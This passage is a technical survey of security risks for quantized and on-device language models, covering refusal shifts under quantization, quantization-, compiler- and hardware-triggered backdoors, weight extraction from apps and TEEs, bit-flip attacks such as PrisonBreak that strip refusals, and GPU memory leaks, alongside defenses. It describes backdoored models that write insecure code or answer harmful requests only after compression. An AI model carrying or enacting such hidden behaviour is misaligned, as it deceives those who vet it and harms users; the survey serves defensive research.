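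Kaya used three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to distinguish a real shift in refusals from instability. One test presented 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to see whether the model would continue it. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. The forced start tests how firmly a model refuses, but it is not a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

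Running the same 16-bit model twice gave identical text, so differences between versions came from the weights. In the forced-start test, 8-bit copies changed the outcome for 3 to 10 percent of requests, even though they predicted ordinary text as well as the originals. Nearly as many outcomes changed in one direction as in the other, and no model's overall rate changed significantly. Li and colleagues' 8-bit versions changed 2 to 12 percent of outcomes, so much of the change they measured may be this background instability.

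At 4 bits, Kaya found two shifts that did not cancel, and they went in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B continued more of the forced replies into harmful content, 24.2 percent instead of 18.0 according to a judge model. Human labels put the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, 34.8 percent instead of 45.0. It had not simply become safer, since it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks.

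The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size. Shuffled and random errors sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the two models' jailbreak compliance, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error appeared to reverse the shift. With the errors halved, Llama-3.2-3B's text prediction barely changed, but its jailbreak compliance was already 5.8 points lower. The direction of each shift thus depended on the pattern of rounding errors, not just their size.

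This is the best evidence so far on how quantization affects refusals, although it comes from three small models. Each model had only six random or shuffled versions, and in Llama-3.2-3B the shuffled versions alone produced about half the real effect. Kaya was the only human annotator.

The result helps explain why other studies disagree. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points under AWQ and GPTQ. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made it comply slightly less. The prompts and software differed, and each build has its own rounding errors. The two studies agree on Q4_K_M, which shifted neither of the models Kaya tested it on. Kaya also reports that Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions in 2025 and found no method consistently safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which moderate 4-bit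 quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

The evidence on optimized attacks is also inconsistent. Rounding makes gradients hard to compute, so attackers may develop an input on the full-precision model and then use it on the quantized one. Huang, Li and colleagues write that such transferred attacks often work better against quantized models. But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a study by Belkhiter and colleagues which found that quantized language models resisted transferred attacks better but were more susceptible to direct ones.

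### Compressing a model without losing its refusals

The simplest protection is to compress less. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, but an 8-bit file takes about twice the memory of a 4-bit one, more than many phones have available.

Another option is to train the model with rounding already applied, as Apple does for its 2-bit phone model. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend this over rounding a finished model. By contrast, *Critical Weight Protection* concludes from the literature that training with rounding tends to weaken safety, while results for rounding afterwards are mixed. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested models trained with rounding, so their results do not show how Apple's model behaves.

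A third approach uses more bits for the parts of the model that matter for safety. Huang, Li and colleagues propose keeping the layers that control refusals at 16 bits and compressing the rest, and *Critical Weight Protection* builds on a similar idea. The equivalent for pruning is to consider each weight's contribution to safety as well as to language when deciding which weights to remove. *Q-resafe* (2025) instead repairs the model after quantization, and Kadadekar cites methods that add a safety objective to quantization itself.

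Engineers need to know which weights to protect, but current measurements are poor guides. Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this did not predict which compressed versions would lose their refusals. The refusal direction in the activations also stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Kaya found that several versions moved along this direction without any change in behavior. A general mix of 4-bit and 6-bit layers, which were not chosen for safety, also did not remove the shift in Qwen2.5-3B.

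Until such methods have been shown to work on many models, developers have to test each compressed file against its original. Li and colleagues suggest doing this after every compression step and undoing any step that changes security too much. The test needs enough prompts to measure the net shift precisely. If a fifth of the outcomes change, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points with 100 prompts and about 4 points with the 400 jailbreak prompts Kaya used.

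Kadadekar proposes a less demanding first check, which measures how much the opening words of a model's refusals have changed. It flagged all ten of the riskiest versions and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. However, Kadadekar tuned the check on those same versions, and simply comparing refusal rates flagged eight of the ten.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

An attacker can also cause such a shift on purpose. As *AGENTQ* (2026) explains, many different full-precision weights round to the same stored value. In the four-weight example, 0.70, 0.27, −0.08 and −0.04 round to the same block as the original weights. With the same inputs, the new weights give 1.20 and the original weights give 1.56 before rounding, but both give 1.40 after it.

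Two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical once quantized. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a well-behaved model whose quantized version matches, or nearly matches, that of a model trained to misbehave. Tests of the published file show normal answers, but quantization erases the small differences that kept the model harmless.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated this kind of backdoor on image classifiers in 2023, and theirs is the only one included in the mobile AI survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues. In 2024, a team at ETH Zurich extended the attack to language models, for simple quantization formats in which an attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.

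GGUF seemed harder to attack because its most widely used formats search for the scale that best fits a whole group of weights, so moving one weight can change how the others round. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that approximate limits on how far each weight can move preserve enough of the rounded model for an attack to work. It tested three models in nine GGUF formats. Compared with full precision, the quantized models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often, inserted the attacker's chosen content 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often. A single published model could carry a backdoor for all nine formats.

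The attacker does not have to tamper with the user's device or the quantization software. Volunteers routinely convert popular models to GGUF and upload the results, so an honest volunteer can activate the backdoor and pass it on without knowing. Egashira and colleagues count more than 70,000 shared models in these formats and over 100 million downloads. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers military and political uses, in which an organization vets a model at full precision and users then quantize it on their own hardware. The attacker in this scenario tries to make the harmful behavior look like the ordinary weakness of a small model.

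More recent attacks use other methods. Zhan and colleagues (2026) insert a few very large weights, which raise the scale and make other weights round to zero, as 2.80 did in the example above. *AGENTQ* extends the threat to agents that call tools, and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) hides the backdoor in an adapter instead of the main model.

Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared defenses on four small models in *ReQOR*. The table shows the results for two of them against ACL, a recent attack that makes the quantized model answer harmful requests. Attack success is in percent. The accuracy columns give the change on MMLU, in percentage points, relative to the undefended quantized model. Seo and colleagues averaged these changes into one figure per defense.

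| Defense | Qwen2.5-3B: attack success | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Gemma-2-2B: attack success | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 0 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Weaker random noise | 33.1 | +1.1 | 43.3 | +1.7 |
| Stronger random noise | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| QVec | 0.0 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −11.4 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2 | +0.4 | 63.0 | −0.3 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7 | −2.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
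| ReQOR, small correction | 2.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 |

Adding random noise to the weights is a simple defense that works surprisingly well. The attack depends on where each weight lies relative to its rounding limits, and noise pushes many weights across them. However, the defender has to choose the right amount of noise, and Seo and colleagues object that this requires testing for an attack whose nature the defender may not know.

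ReQOR uses the published full-precision model as a reference because that model behaves well even if an attacker made it. It runs harmless text through the quantized model, gives each full-precision layer the same input as its quantized counterpart, and records how their outputs differ. It then adds a correction for the main differences. The small version uses about 3.2 percent more memory and greatly reduced the success of the large-weight attack, which mostly defeated the other defenses. Whoever quantizes the model can apply ReQOR, but a user who downloads only the finished GGUF file lacks the reference.

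Quantization itself triggers these backdoors, so a tester does not have to guess a secret phrase. Inserted advertising or needless refusals should show up in ordinary conversations with the quantized model. Insecure code and failures to refuse harmful requests are harder to notice and need tests designed to find them.

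## Stealing or altering a model stored on the device

A quantization backdoor is in the model file before the user downloads it. Other attacks target a model already stored on a device. The device's owner may try to copy the model's weights, and an intruder may try to change them.

### What a thief gains

Anyone can download Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 4, so extracting their weights from an app gains an attacker almost nothing. At most, the attacker learns which version the app uses, which helps in preparing inputs to mislead the model. But according to *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a proprietary model may cost millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor who copies its weights gets it for free.

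Many companies take a public model and train private adapters for it, so the adapters are the only part worth stealing. A common defense is to put all the adapters inside a TEE, but *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the constant traffic between the TEE and the rest of the device makes this slow. It shields only the adapters that would help a thief most and runs the others on the GPU.

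### Three ways the weights get out

The easiest way to steal a model is to extract its file from an app. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe tools that unpack an app and search it for file extensions typical of models, such as .tflite, or for words typical of AI software. Extraction is harder when a compiler has turned the model into an executable program. One tool, REDLC, handles this case by working out the original operations from the machine code and rebuilding a model that an attacker can train further.

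The study that extracted 16,500 models from Android apps shows that extraction works on a large scale. Attackers can also use extraction to prepare another attack. Smart App Attack studied 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted public models. Misleading inputs prepared with similar public models succeeded against 38 of the apps.

Encrypting the model file still leaves the weights exposed in memory, because the runtime must decrypt them before using them. Tools such as ModelXtractor and AdvDroid monitor an app as it loads its model and copy the decrypted weights, although the larger study of Android apps found that such techniques often fail on real apps.

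Side channels reveal less about a model. Liu and Wang recorded the power consumption of known models, trained a program to recognize the patterns, and used it to infer an unknown model's structure. DeepCache infers similar information from how a model's calculations displace data in the processor's cache. A thief would learn little this way about a language model built on Llama, because its structure is already in a public configuration file. The weights are the expensive part, and reconstructing billions of them from power or timing measurements is much harder than reconstructing a list of layers.

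None of these app studies reports extracting a model that generates text. The file and memory techniques should also work on language models, because a language model is also a file that the runtime has to load in usable form. Its size may make it easier to find, since few other things in an app take up more than a gigabyte.

A customer can also train an imitation on the model's answers without seeing the weights, and protecting the stored model doesn't prevent this. Researchers designing such protections therefore usually aim to leave a thief no better off than someone who can only query the model.

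### Disguising the model in software

Obfuscation makes a model harder to find and read, and it requires no special hardware. ModelObfuscator, for example, renames the parts of a model, moves its parameters into the program code, and adds layers and connections that serve only to confuse attackers. The device still has to carry out the real calculation, so an attacker who observes it for long enough can separate the useful steps from the decoys. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the tool, later showed that it was vulnerable. Obfuscation delays attackers, which may be enough for a model that its owner replaces every few months.

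### Running the whole model in a TEE

TZ-LLM runs an entire language model inside TrustZone, a TEE common in Arm-based phones. Wang, Shi and colleagues first measured what would make a simple version too slow. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks of memory. Llama-3-8B at 8 bits needs 8 GB, and reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the system has to allocate it each time the user makes a request.

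On the test board, preparing the model to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) delayed its start by 11.6 seconds. Initialization took 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights 0.9 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent reading the weights from storage. The CPU then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, because the TEE had no access to the neural processing unit (NPU).

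TZ-LLM reduces both delays. A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can load and decrypt later layers while it computes the earlier ones. If memory allows, it also keeps some early layers ready for the next request. To give the TEE access to the NPU, Wang, Shi and colleagues split the NPU's driver, the software that operates it. The ordinary operating system keeps the larger part, which handles scheduling and power. The part in the TEE is only about 1,000 lines of code. It starts protected jobs and locks the rest of the system out of the NPU while they run. Moving the full driver into the TEE would have meant trusting more than 60,000 lines.

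TZ-LLM was tested on an Orange Pi, a small single-board computer, with models including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with running outside the TEE, the average time to the first token rose by 5.2 to 28.3 percent, depending on the model and task, and decoding, the generation of further tokens, slowed by 1.3 to 4.9 percent. These figures are encouraging, but the baseline also loaded its weights while computing. An app that keeps its whole model in memory would start faster, so switching it to TZ-LLM could increase the time to the first token by more than 28 percent.

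The design protects the weights, the activations and the key-value cache from a compromised operating system. Wang, Shi and colleagues exclude four kinds of attack:

- physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt what the memory chips hold
- side channels
- attacks on the cryptography
- denial of service, which stops the model from working but doesn't reveal it.

The first two exclusions matter most, because a model thief who owns the phone can open it and attach instruments. TZ-LLM therefore protects well against malicious apps and users who take over the operating system, but not against an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory.

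### Splitting the work between a TEE and a GPU

Many TEEs cannot use an accelerator, so running a whole model inside one is very slow. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that doing so multiplied response time by 112, compared with 1.49 for its own method, which gives disguised weights to the accelerator. TZ-LLM's much smaller overhead suggests that most of this slowdown comes from the missing accelerator rather than from the isolation itself.

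In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) split a model between a GPU and an SGX enclave, Intel's version of a TEE. The enclave holds the parts they consider most useful to a thief, including adapters and the layers that compute queries, keys and values. The GPU does other work on masked data. Their prototype generated 8.4 tokens per second, compared with 17.4 on the GPU alone and 1.8 in the TEE alone. They measured these speeds on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090, using a Llama-2 model cut down to four layers, so the figures don't apply to phones.

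It is also unclear exactly what SecureInfer protects. Nayan and colleagues write in their abstract that non-linear layers run inside the TEE, but their list of components assigns activation functions, which are non-linear, to the GPU. Their extraction test doesn't resolve this, because the attacker only queried the model and trained an imitation on its answers. The imitation became much worse when they added the TEE and slightly randomized the outputs, but the randomization probably explains the decline, since a query attack doesn't access the weights.

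### How ArrowMatch undid the disguises

A TEE can use an untrusted GPU without revealing the weights by disguising them first. A typical scheme multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a secret number and shuffles the columns. The GPU calculates with the disguised matrix, and the TEE reverses the changes in the result. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, the GPU performs 9.4 million multiplications per token and the TEE only about 3,000.

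Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Game of Arrows* that neither scaling a column nor moving it to another position changes its direction. Fine-tuning a public model barely changes it either. Suppose a public column is (3, 4) and fine-tuning turns it into (3.1, 3.9). The TEE then halves it to (1.55, 1.95) and moves it to another position. The disguised column's cosine similarity to the original public column is still 0.9996, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Its similarity to another public column, (4, −3), is 0.03. An attacker can therefore match the disguised columns to the public ones by comparing every pair.

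Real models are just as easy to match. The cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a private column and its public original averaged 0.0006, while the next closest public column was at 0.80. ArrowMatch uses these matches to undo the shuffle, estimates the secret multipliers from the lengths of the vectors, and refines the copy with a few answers from the protected model. It identified more than 98 percent of the columns correctly. The resulting copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of an attacker limited to queries, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection.

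Wang, Dong and colleagues tested five disguises, including TransLinkGuard, but left out CoreGuard and KV-Shield because they use the same shuffle as TransLinkGuard. The result casts doubt on all three, which are among the five defenses for language models that Tsiatsikas and colleagues found in their review.

The attack needs a public model to compare against, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that a company trained from scratch and never published. The experiments also used fairly old and small models, which were BERT, two versions of GPT-2 and an image model. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, which is within the size range of models that currently run on phones.

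### ArrowCloak and its failure

In the same paper, Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. Before shuffling, it turns each private column w into

p × w + q × v,

where p and q are secret numbers that differ for each column and v is a secret mask vector that all columns share. The TEE can subtract the mask's effect with little extra work. On a computer with SGX, ArrowCloak had 2.83 times less overhead than running everything in the TEE, and it reduced ArrowMatch to roughly the level of a query attack.

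The defence lasted about a year. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) presented ArrowRevelio, an attack that exploits the shared mask. If every column in the example has a third number, initially 0, and the mask adds 5 to it, the disguised column (1.55, 1.95, 5) has a similarity of only 0.45 to the public column (3, 4, 0). But the mask has shifted all the columns along the same line, so an attacker who finds this line and ignores movement along it recovers the original similarity of 0.9996. In a real model the line can point anywhere, but an attacker can use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to find it as the direction in which the columns vary most.

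ArrowRevelio matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns in six tests without querying the protected model. The reconstructed classifiers classified 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs the same way as the originals. The tests included image models as well as BERT and GPT-2, both used as classifiers.

Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak would require solving "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a secret from slightly wrong equations, which cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors, but Wang, Dong and colleagues showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can take a similar form.

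Using more mask directions protects the model better. With 512 directions in BERT, ArrowRevelio still matched 99.98 percent of the columns, but the copy agreed with the original on only 48 percent of inputs. The task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, so the copy was no better than random guessing. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the matching still succeeds, but the stolen copy in this test was useless. However, BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so a mask with 512 directions gives up much of the saving that made disguises attractive.

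Other disguises may have related weaknesses. LoRO also builds its masks from a limited number of directions, although Liu and colleagues' attack targeted ArrowCloak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports a flaw in systems that prepare a fixed set of secrets in advance and reuse them to save time. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) concludes that existing schemes are either secure and slow or fast and insecure, and proposes another. Given these weaknesses, the owner of a valuable model should run the whole model in a TEE wherever the device allows it, and otherwise assume that a determined customer can recover the disguised weights.

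### Changing the stored weights

An attacker who can write to the model file can make the model less accurate, remove its refusals or plant a backdoor. Mobile formats usually contain only what a device needs to run the model, so the model is awkward to retrain. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rebuilds an editable copy of the model and calculates the harmful weights directly instead of training them. The altered model still works normally on harmless inputs. If the language model is open, the attacker can fine-tune the published weights without rebuilding the model.

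Getting an altered model file onto a victim's device is harder than altering it, unless the attacker uploads the file where people look for models and the victim downloads it.

A digital signature reliably reveals whether a model file has been altered since it was signed. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The device recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when it was signed. A volunteer can unknowingly sign a GGUF file that contains a quantization backdoor, and the signature will be valid. An intruder who controls the operating system can also disable the check unless it runs in a TEE or as part of a protected startup process.

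*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way for device makers to ensure that only authorized models run on their hardware. The developer embeds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the activations of the model's layers, and code in a TEE checks for it while the model runs. This can expose a replacement model, but a watermark designed to survive interference may also survive a small malicious change, so the check can supplement a hash but not replace it.

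### Flipping single bits in memory

Even a correctly signed model can change after loading. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows. Accessing some rows rapidly can drain charge from a neighboring row and flip its bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write. The file in storage stays intact, so checking it again doesn't detect the change, but reloading the model usually removes the damage.

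Flipping as few as three bits can compromise a model. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two earlier attacks that each used three flips. PrisonBreak reduced Llama-2-7B's refusals by 86 percent and preserved 98 percent of its ordinary accuracy. GenBFA cut Llama-3-8B's MMLU score from 67 percent to zero, but the model then produced gibberish, which any user would notice.

SilentStriker flips bits in a model to make it give wrong answers in fluent language. It chooses flips that make the important words of a correct answer less likely without making the text as a whole less natural. After 50 flips, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 65.7 percent. Another language model's rating of how natural the answers sounded fell only from 66 to 61 out of 100.

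Xu, Peng and colleagues were interested in edge devices, but they ran the experiments on data-center GPUs and simulated the bit flips. They also assumed that the attacker knows every weight and can flip any chosen bit. Knowing the weights is realistic for open models, but the assumption about flipping bits is harder to meet, because only certain bits in real memory flip and the attacker has to place an important weight in one of those locations.

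### Whether 4-bit models are more fragile

The effect of flipping a bit in a model weight depends less on how many bits the weight has than on what the flipped bit represents. A signed 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, and its top bit is worth −8, so setting that bit turns 3 into −5. A 16-bit floating-point weight, usually in FP16 or BF16 format, includes an exponent, and flipping the exponent's top bit can multiply the weight enormously.

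| Number in memory | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weight with a scale of 0.1 | 3, used as 0.3 | −5, used as −0.5 |
| FP16 weight | 0.01 | about 655 |
| BF16 weight | 0.01 | about 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| FP16 scale of a 4-bit block | 0.1 | about 6,554 |

A 4-bit weight can change by at most eight times the scale, which is 0.8 here. An 8-bit weight in a block with the same largest value could change by about 0.7, so the maximum change is nearly the same in both formats.

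The scale is the weak point of a quantized model. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 scale can change it from 0.1 to 6,554, which makes every nonzero weight in the block 65,536 times as large. If 32 four-bit weights share one FP16 scale, the block has 144 bits, and only one of them is the scale's top exponent bit. In an unquantized FP16 model, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit. A random fault is therefore nine times less likely to hit such a bit in the 4-bit model, which also takes up less than a third of the memory. The lower odds give little protection against an attacker who can choose which bit to flip.

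Experimental results mostly support this reasoning. In SilentStriker, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed after about 20 bit flips in the 8-bit version and about 40 in the 4-bit version. The 4-bit version used FP4, a format with 16 fixed values, and the attack changed only weights, not scales. *TFL* (2026), a study of targeted bit flips, likewise notes that 8-bit integers usually require more flips than BF16.

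*SBFA* (2025) appears to contradict this, claiming that a single bit flip brings models to near-zero accuracy in both BF16 and 8-bit form. But according to the more detailed account of its results, a single flip typically causes this collapse in BF16 models and in attacks that may also change the floating-point numbers left in a quantized model, which fits the idea that those numbers are the weak point. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defense for language models, cites a 2025 attack that targets scales, but in vision transformers. The claim that 4-bit models are generally more fragile is therefore unsupported for the weights themselves, but the scales of 4-bit language models should be tested directly.

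*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most dramatic claims. It reports that flipping one bit in a GGUF file made a model answer ordinary questions with "humans should be exterminated", and that a flip in as little as 31.7 seconds reduced accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. The paper calls the files quantized, but its analysis assumes 16 bits per weight. Its "remote" attacker already runs a program on the victim's machine. It found smaller models more vulnerable, whereas *SBFA* found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability. The description of the set-up also mentions units of 500 flips, which is hard to reconcile with a single-bit result, so the findings need independent confirmation.

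### Real faults in GPU memory

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA graphics card, an RTX A6000. The researchers found only eight, in four sections of the card's memory, but used such flips to reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card, compared with 16 to 758 in earlier GPU attacks. At the highest rate, roughly one bit in 22,000 can flip, which would be about 600,000 bits in a 1.6 GB model. An attacker would be much more likely to find a useful one among that many.

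The attacker in *GPUThor* needs no administrator rights but must be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. That is plausible on an office server that several people share. It is less plausible on a phone, which uses a different type of memory and doesn't run strangers' GPU programs unless the user installs a malicious app. *GPUThor* demonstrates crashes and the takeover of a system, but not a change in a language model's answers. Studies of language models mostly simulate the bit flips, so there is still little evidence for a precise attack on a quantized language model in real memory.

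NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defense. ECC memory stores extra check bits, in this case probably one byte for every 16 bytes of data, which let the memory system repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three flipped bits can cause a wrong repair that goes undetected. The check bits take up about 6 percent of the memory. According to Xu, Peng and colleagues, edge devices usually lack ECC.

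ECC stopped the earlier GPU attacks, but not this one. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two bit flips and 2 groups with three. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an error it could not repair about once an hour, and each error stopped the GPU until someone reset it. But the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and programs could still use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used this delay, as well as undetected triple flips, to gain full control of the computer. An attacker with that control can copy or replace any model that isn't in a TEE, without searching for a critical weight.

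## How mixed hardware and software create new weaknesses

Two devices running a model with the same weights can give different answers, because the processor and software determine how the calculations run. These differences are usually harmless, but they matter for security when a developer tests a model on one device and users run it on another, or when an attacker designs a model to misbehave on only one kind of device.

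### Why identical weights can give different answers

Processors round the result of almost every calculation with fractions, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a device keeps three significant digits and calculates the score for starting a reply with "Sure" as

10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04.

The first device adds from left to right. Its first addition gives 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, and each later addition also rounds to 10.0. A second device adds the small numbers first and gets 0.16, so its total is 10.16, which rounds to 10.2. If these totals are the scores for "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 10.1 on both devices, the first device starts its reply with "Sorry" and the second with "Sure". Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

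Real differences are much smaller. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) compares two NVIDIA data-center GPUs on adding up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905 because their multiplication routines group the numbers differently.

Other differences come from the precisions a processor supports. One may calculate with 16-bit fractions and another with 8-bit integers. Compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular processor, also rewrite operations to save time. In an example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a compiler turns

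((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) ÷ √1.0 into 0.1 × x + 0.2.

The two formulas are equal on paper, but the processor rounds at different points.

The runtime adds another source of variation when it gives the ordinary processor an operation that the accelerator can't perform. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that the choice of processor also depends on available memory. Two identical phones may therefore calculate differently if one is short of memory.

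Chen and colleagues measured the effect of compilation on three image classifiers, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The compiled models' outputs never exactly matched the original models' outputs, but the largest differences were below one millionth, and no predictions changed in a sample of 100 inputs.

As with quantization, errors this small matter only when the two highest scores are almost tied, but attackers can search for inputs that produce such ties. In 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, Chen and colleagues found image patterns that nobody had planted but that changed the compiled model's prediction at least 80 percent of the time. They concede that the patterns were fairly large, so the result is better evidence of instability than of a practical attack.

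### Data left in a GPU's memory

GPUs also differ in how well they separate programs from each other. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's "local memory". Each of a GPU's many small computing units has this fast memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, for values it uses repeatedly. The affected GPUs did not clear it between programs.

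Trail of Bits demonstrated the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT while a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions in llama.cpp. Each query leaked about 181 MB, which was enough to identify which public model was running, though far too little to copy it. The attacker could then download the model's weights. The input to the model's last layer was about 4 KB and fitted entirely into local memory. With this input and the public weights, the attacker could repeat the last layer's calculation and obtain the next token. Doing so for every token reproduced the answer, apart from some missing, repeated or wrong words.

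The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU but usually needs no special privileges. The demonstration was somewhat artificial, because Trail of Bits had replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with a more typical one to simplify the attack. On phones, a malicious app had to run side by side with the victim's app, or the user had to switch quickly between the two, because the malicious app could not eavesdrop from the background.

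The same model and runtime could thus leak a conversation on one GPU and not on another:

| GPU maker | Affected | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | In A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| AMD | Yes | None at disclosure; optional protection from May 2024 |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Software released in December 2023 |
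| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in Trail of Bits' tests | None needed on the tested hardware |

App developers can try to protect their users by overwriting local memory with zeros at the end of each GPU program, but a compiler may remove this step because no later instruction uses the zeros. Some AMD drivers did clear the memory, but in a separate GPU program, so an attacker's program could run in between. A reliable fix needs to come from the GPU maker and make the calculation and the clearing inseparable.

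### Late updates and faulty file loaders

Such fixes can take a long time to reach users. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, the Windows driver that protects the RX 7900 XT came out in June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. AMD planned the equivalent driver for its RX 5000 and 6000 cards for October 2025. Even after installation, the protection stays off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down systems where several programs use the GPU at once, because it stops them from running in parallel.

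Runtimes have their own flaws, and the code that reads model files is an obvious target. A model file includes a count of the numbers it contains, which the runtime uses to reserve memory. If the runtime doesn't check this count, a malicious file can exploit it, even if the model's weights are harmless. For example, the count may be 1,073,741,825 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 4,294,967,300 bytes in total. A 32-bit counter can't hold a total that large, so it starts again from zero and ends at 4. The runtime then reserves only 4 bytes and writes far more data than fits, which can crash the app or let the file's author run code on the device.

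How long a known flaw stays exploitable depends on who distributes the runtime. If every app contains its own copy, each developer has to adopt the corrected version and each user has to install the update. A shared system service such as Android's AICore needs only one update per phone, but until that update arrives, the flaw exposes every app that uses the service.

### Backdoors that a compiler or processor activates

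Quantization can activate a hidden backdoor, and so can the much smaller differences between compilers or processors. Such attacks suit edge deployment because, as Chen and colleagues point out, developers often have to compile a model before it can run on a phone.

The attack places a threshold inside an image classifier, at a point where compilation slightly changes the numbers. For example, a picture with the attacker's trigger pattern might produce 4.999999 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one. A layer that passes on only the amount above 5 then outputs zero in the original model and a tiny positive number in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to turn that tiny number into a wrong answer.

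In tests of six classifiers, the trigger had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious. After compilation, it worked on 96.6 to 100 percent of pictures. It also worked 99 percent of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, when they were used to classify text.

Möller and colleagues developed an attack that needs no trigger pattern. They adjusted an image model until its two most likely labels for a chosen picture were almost tied, then made small changes until two GPUs gave it different labels. This succeeded more than 94 percent of the time on every pair of GPU setups whose results differed at all. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. However, the attack works only for pictures chosen in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four.

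Two studies from 2026 extend the idea to models that generate text. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) trained one adapter to amplify the numerical differences between platforms and a second to change the model's behavior in response. Given identical requests, one version of the backdoored model was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as elsewhere. Its scores on two standard tests were similar across platforms. The attacker needs access to the same kind of hardware and software as the victim, but the attack doesn't require a secret phrase in the prompt.

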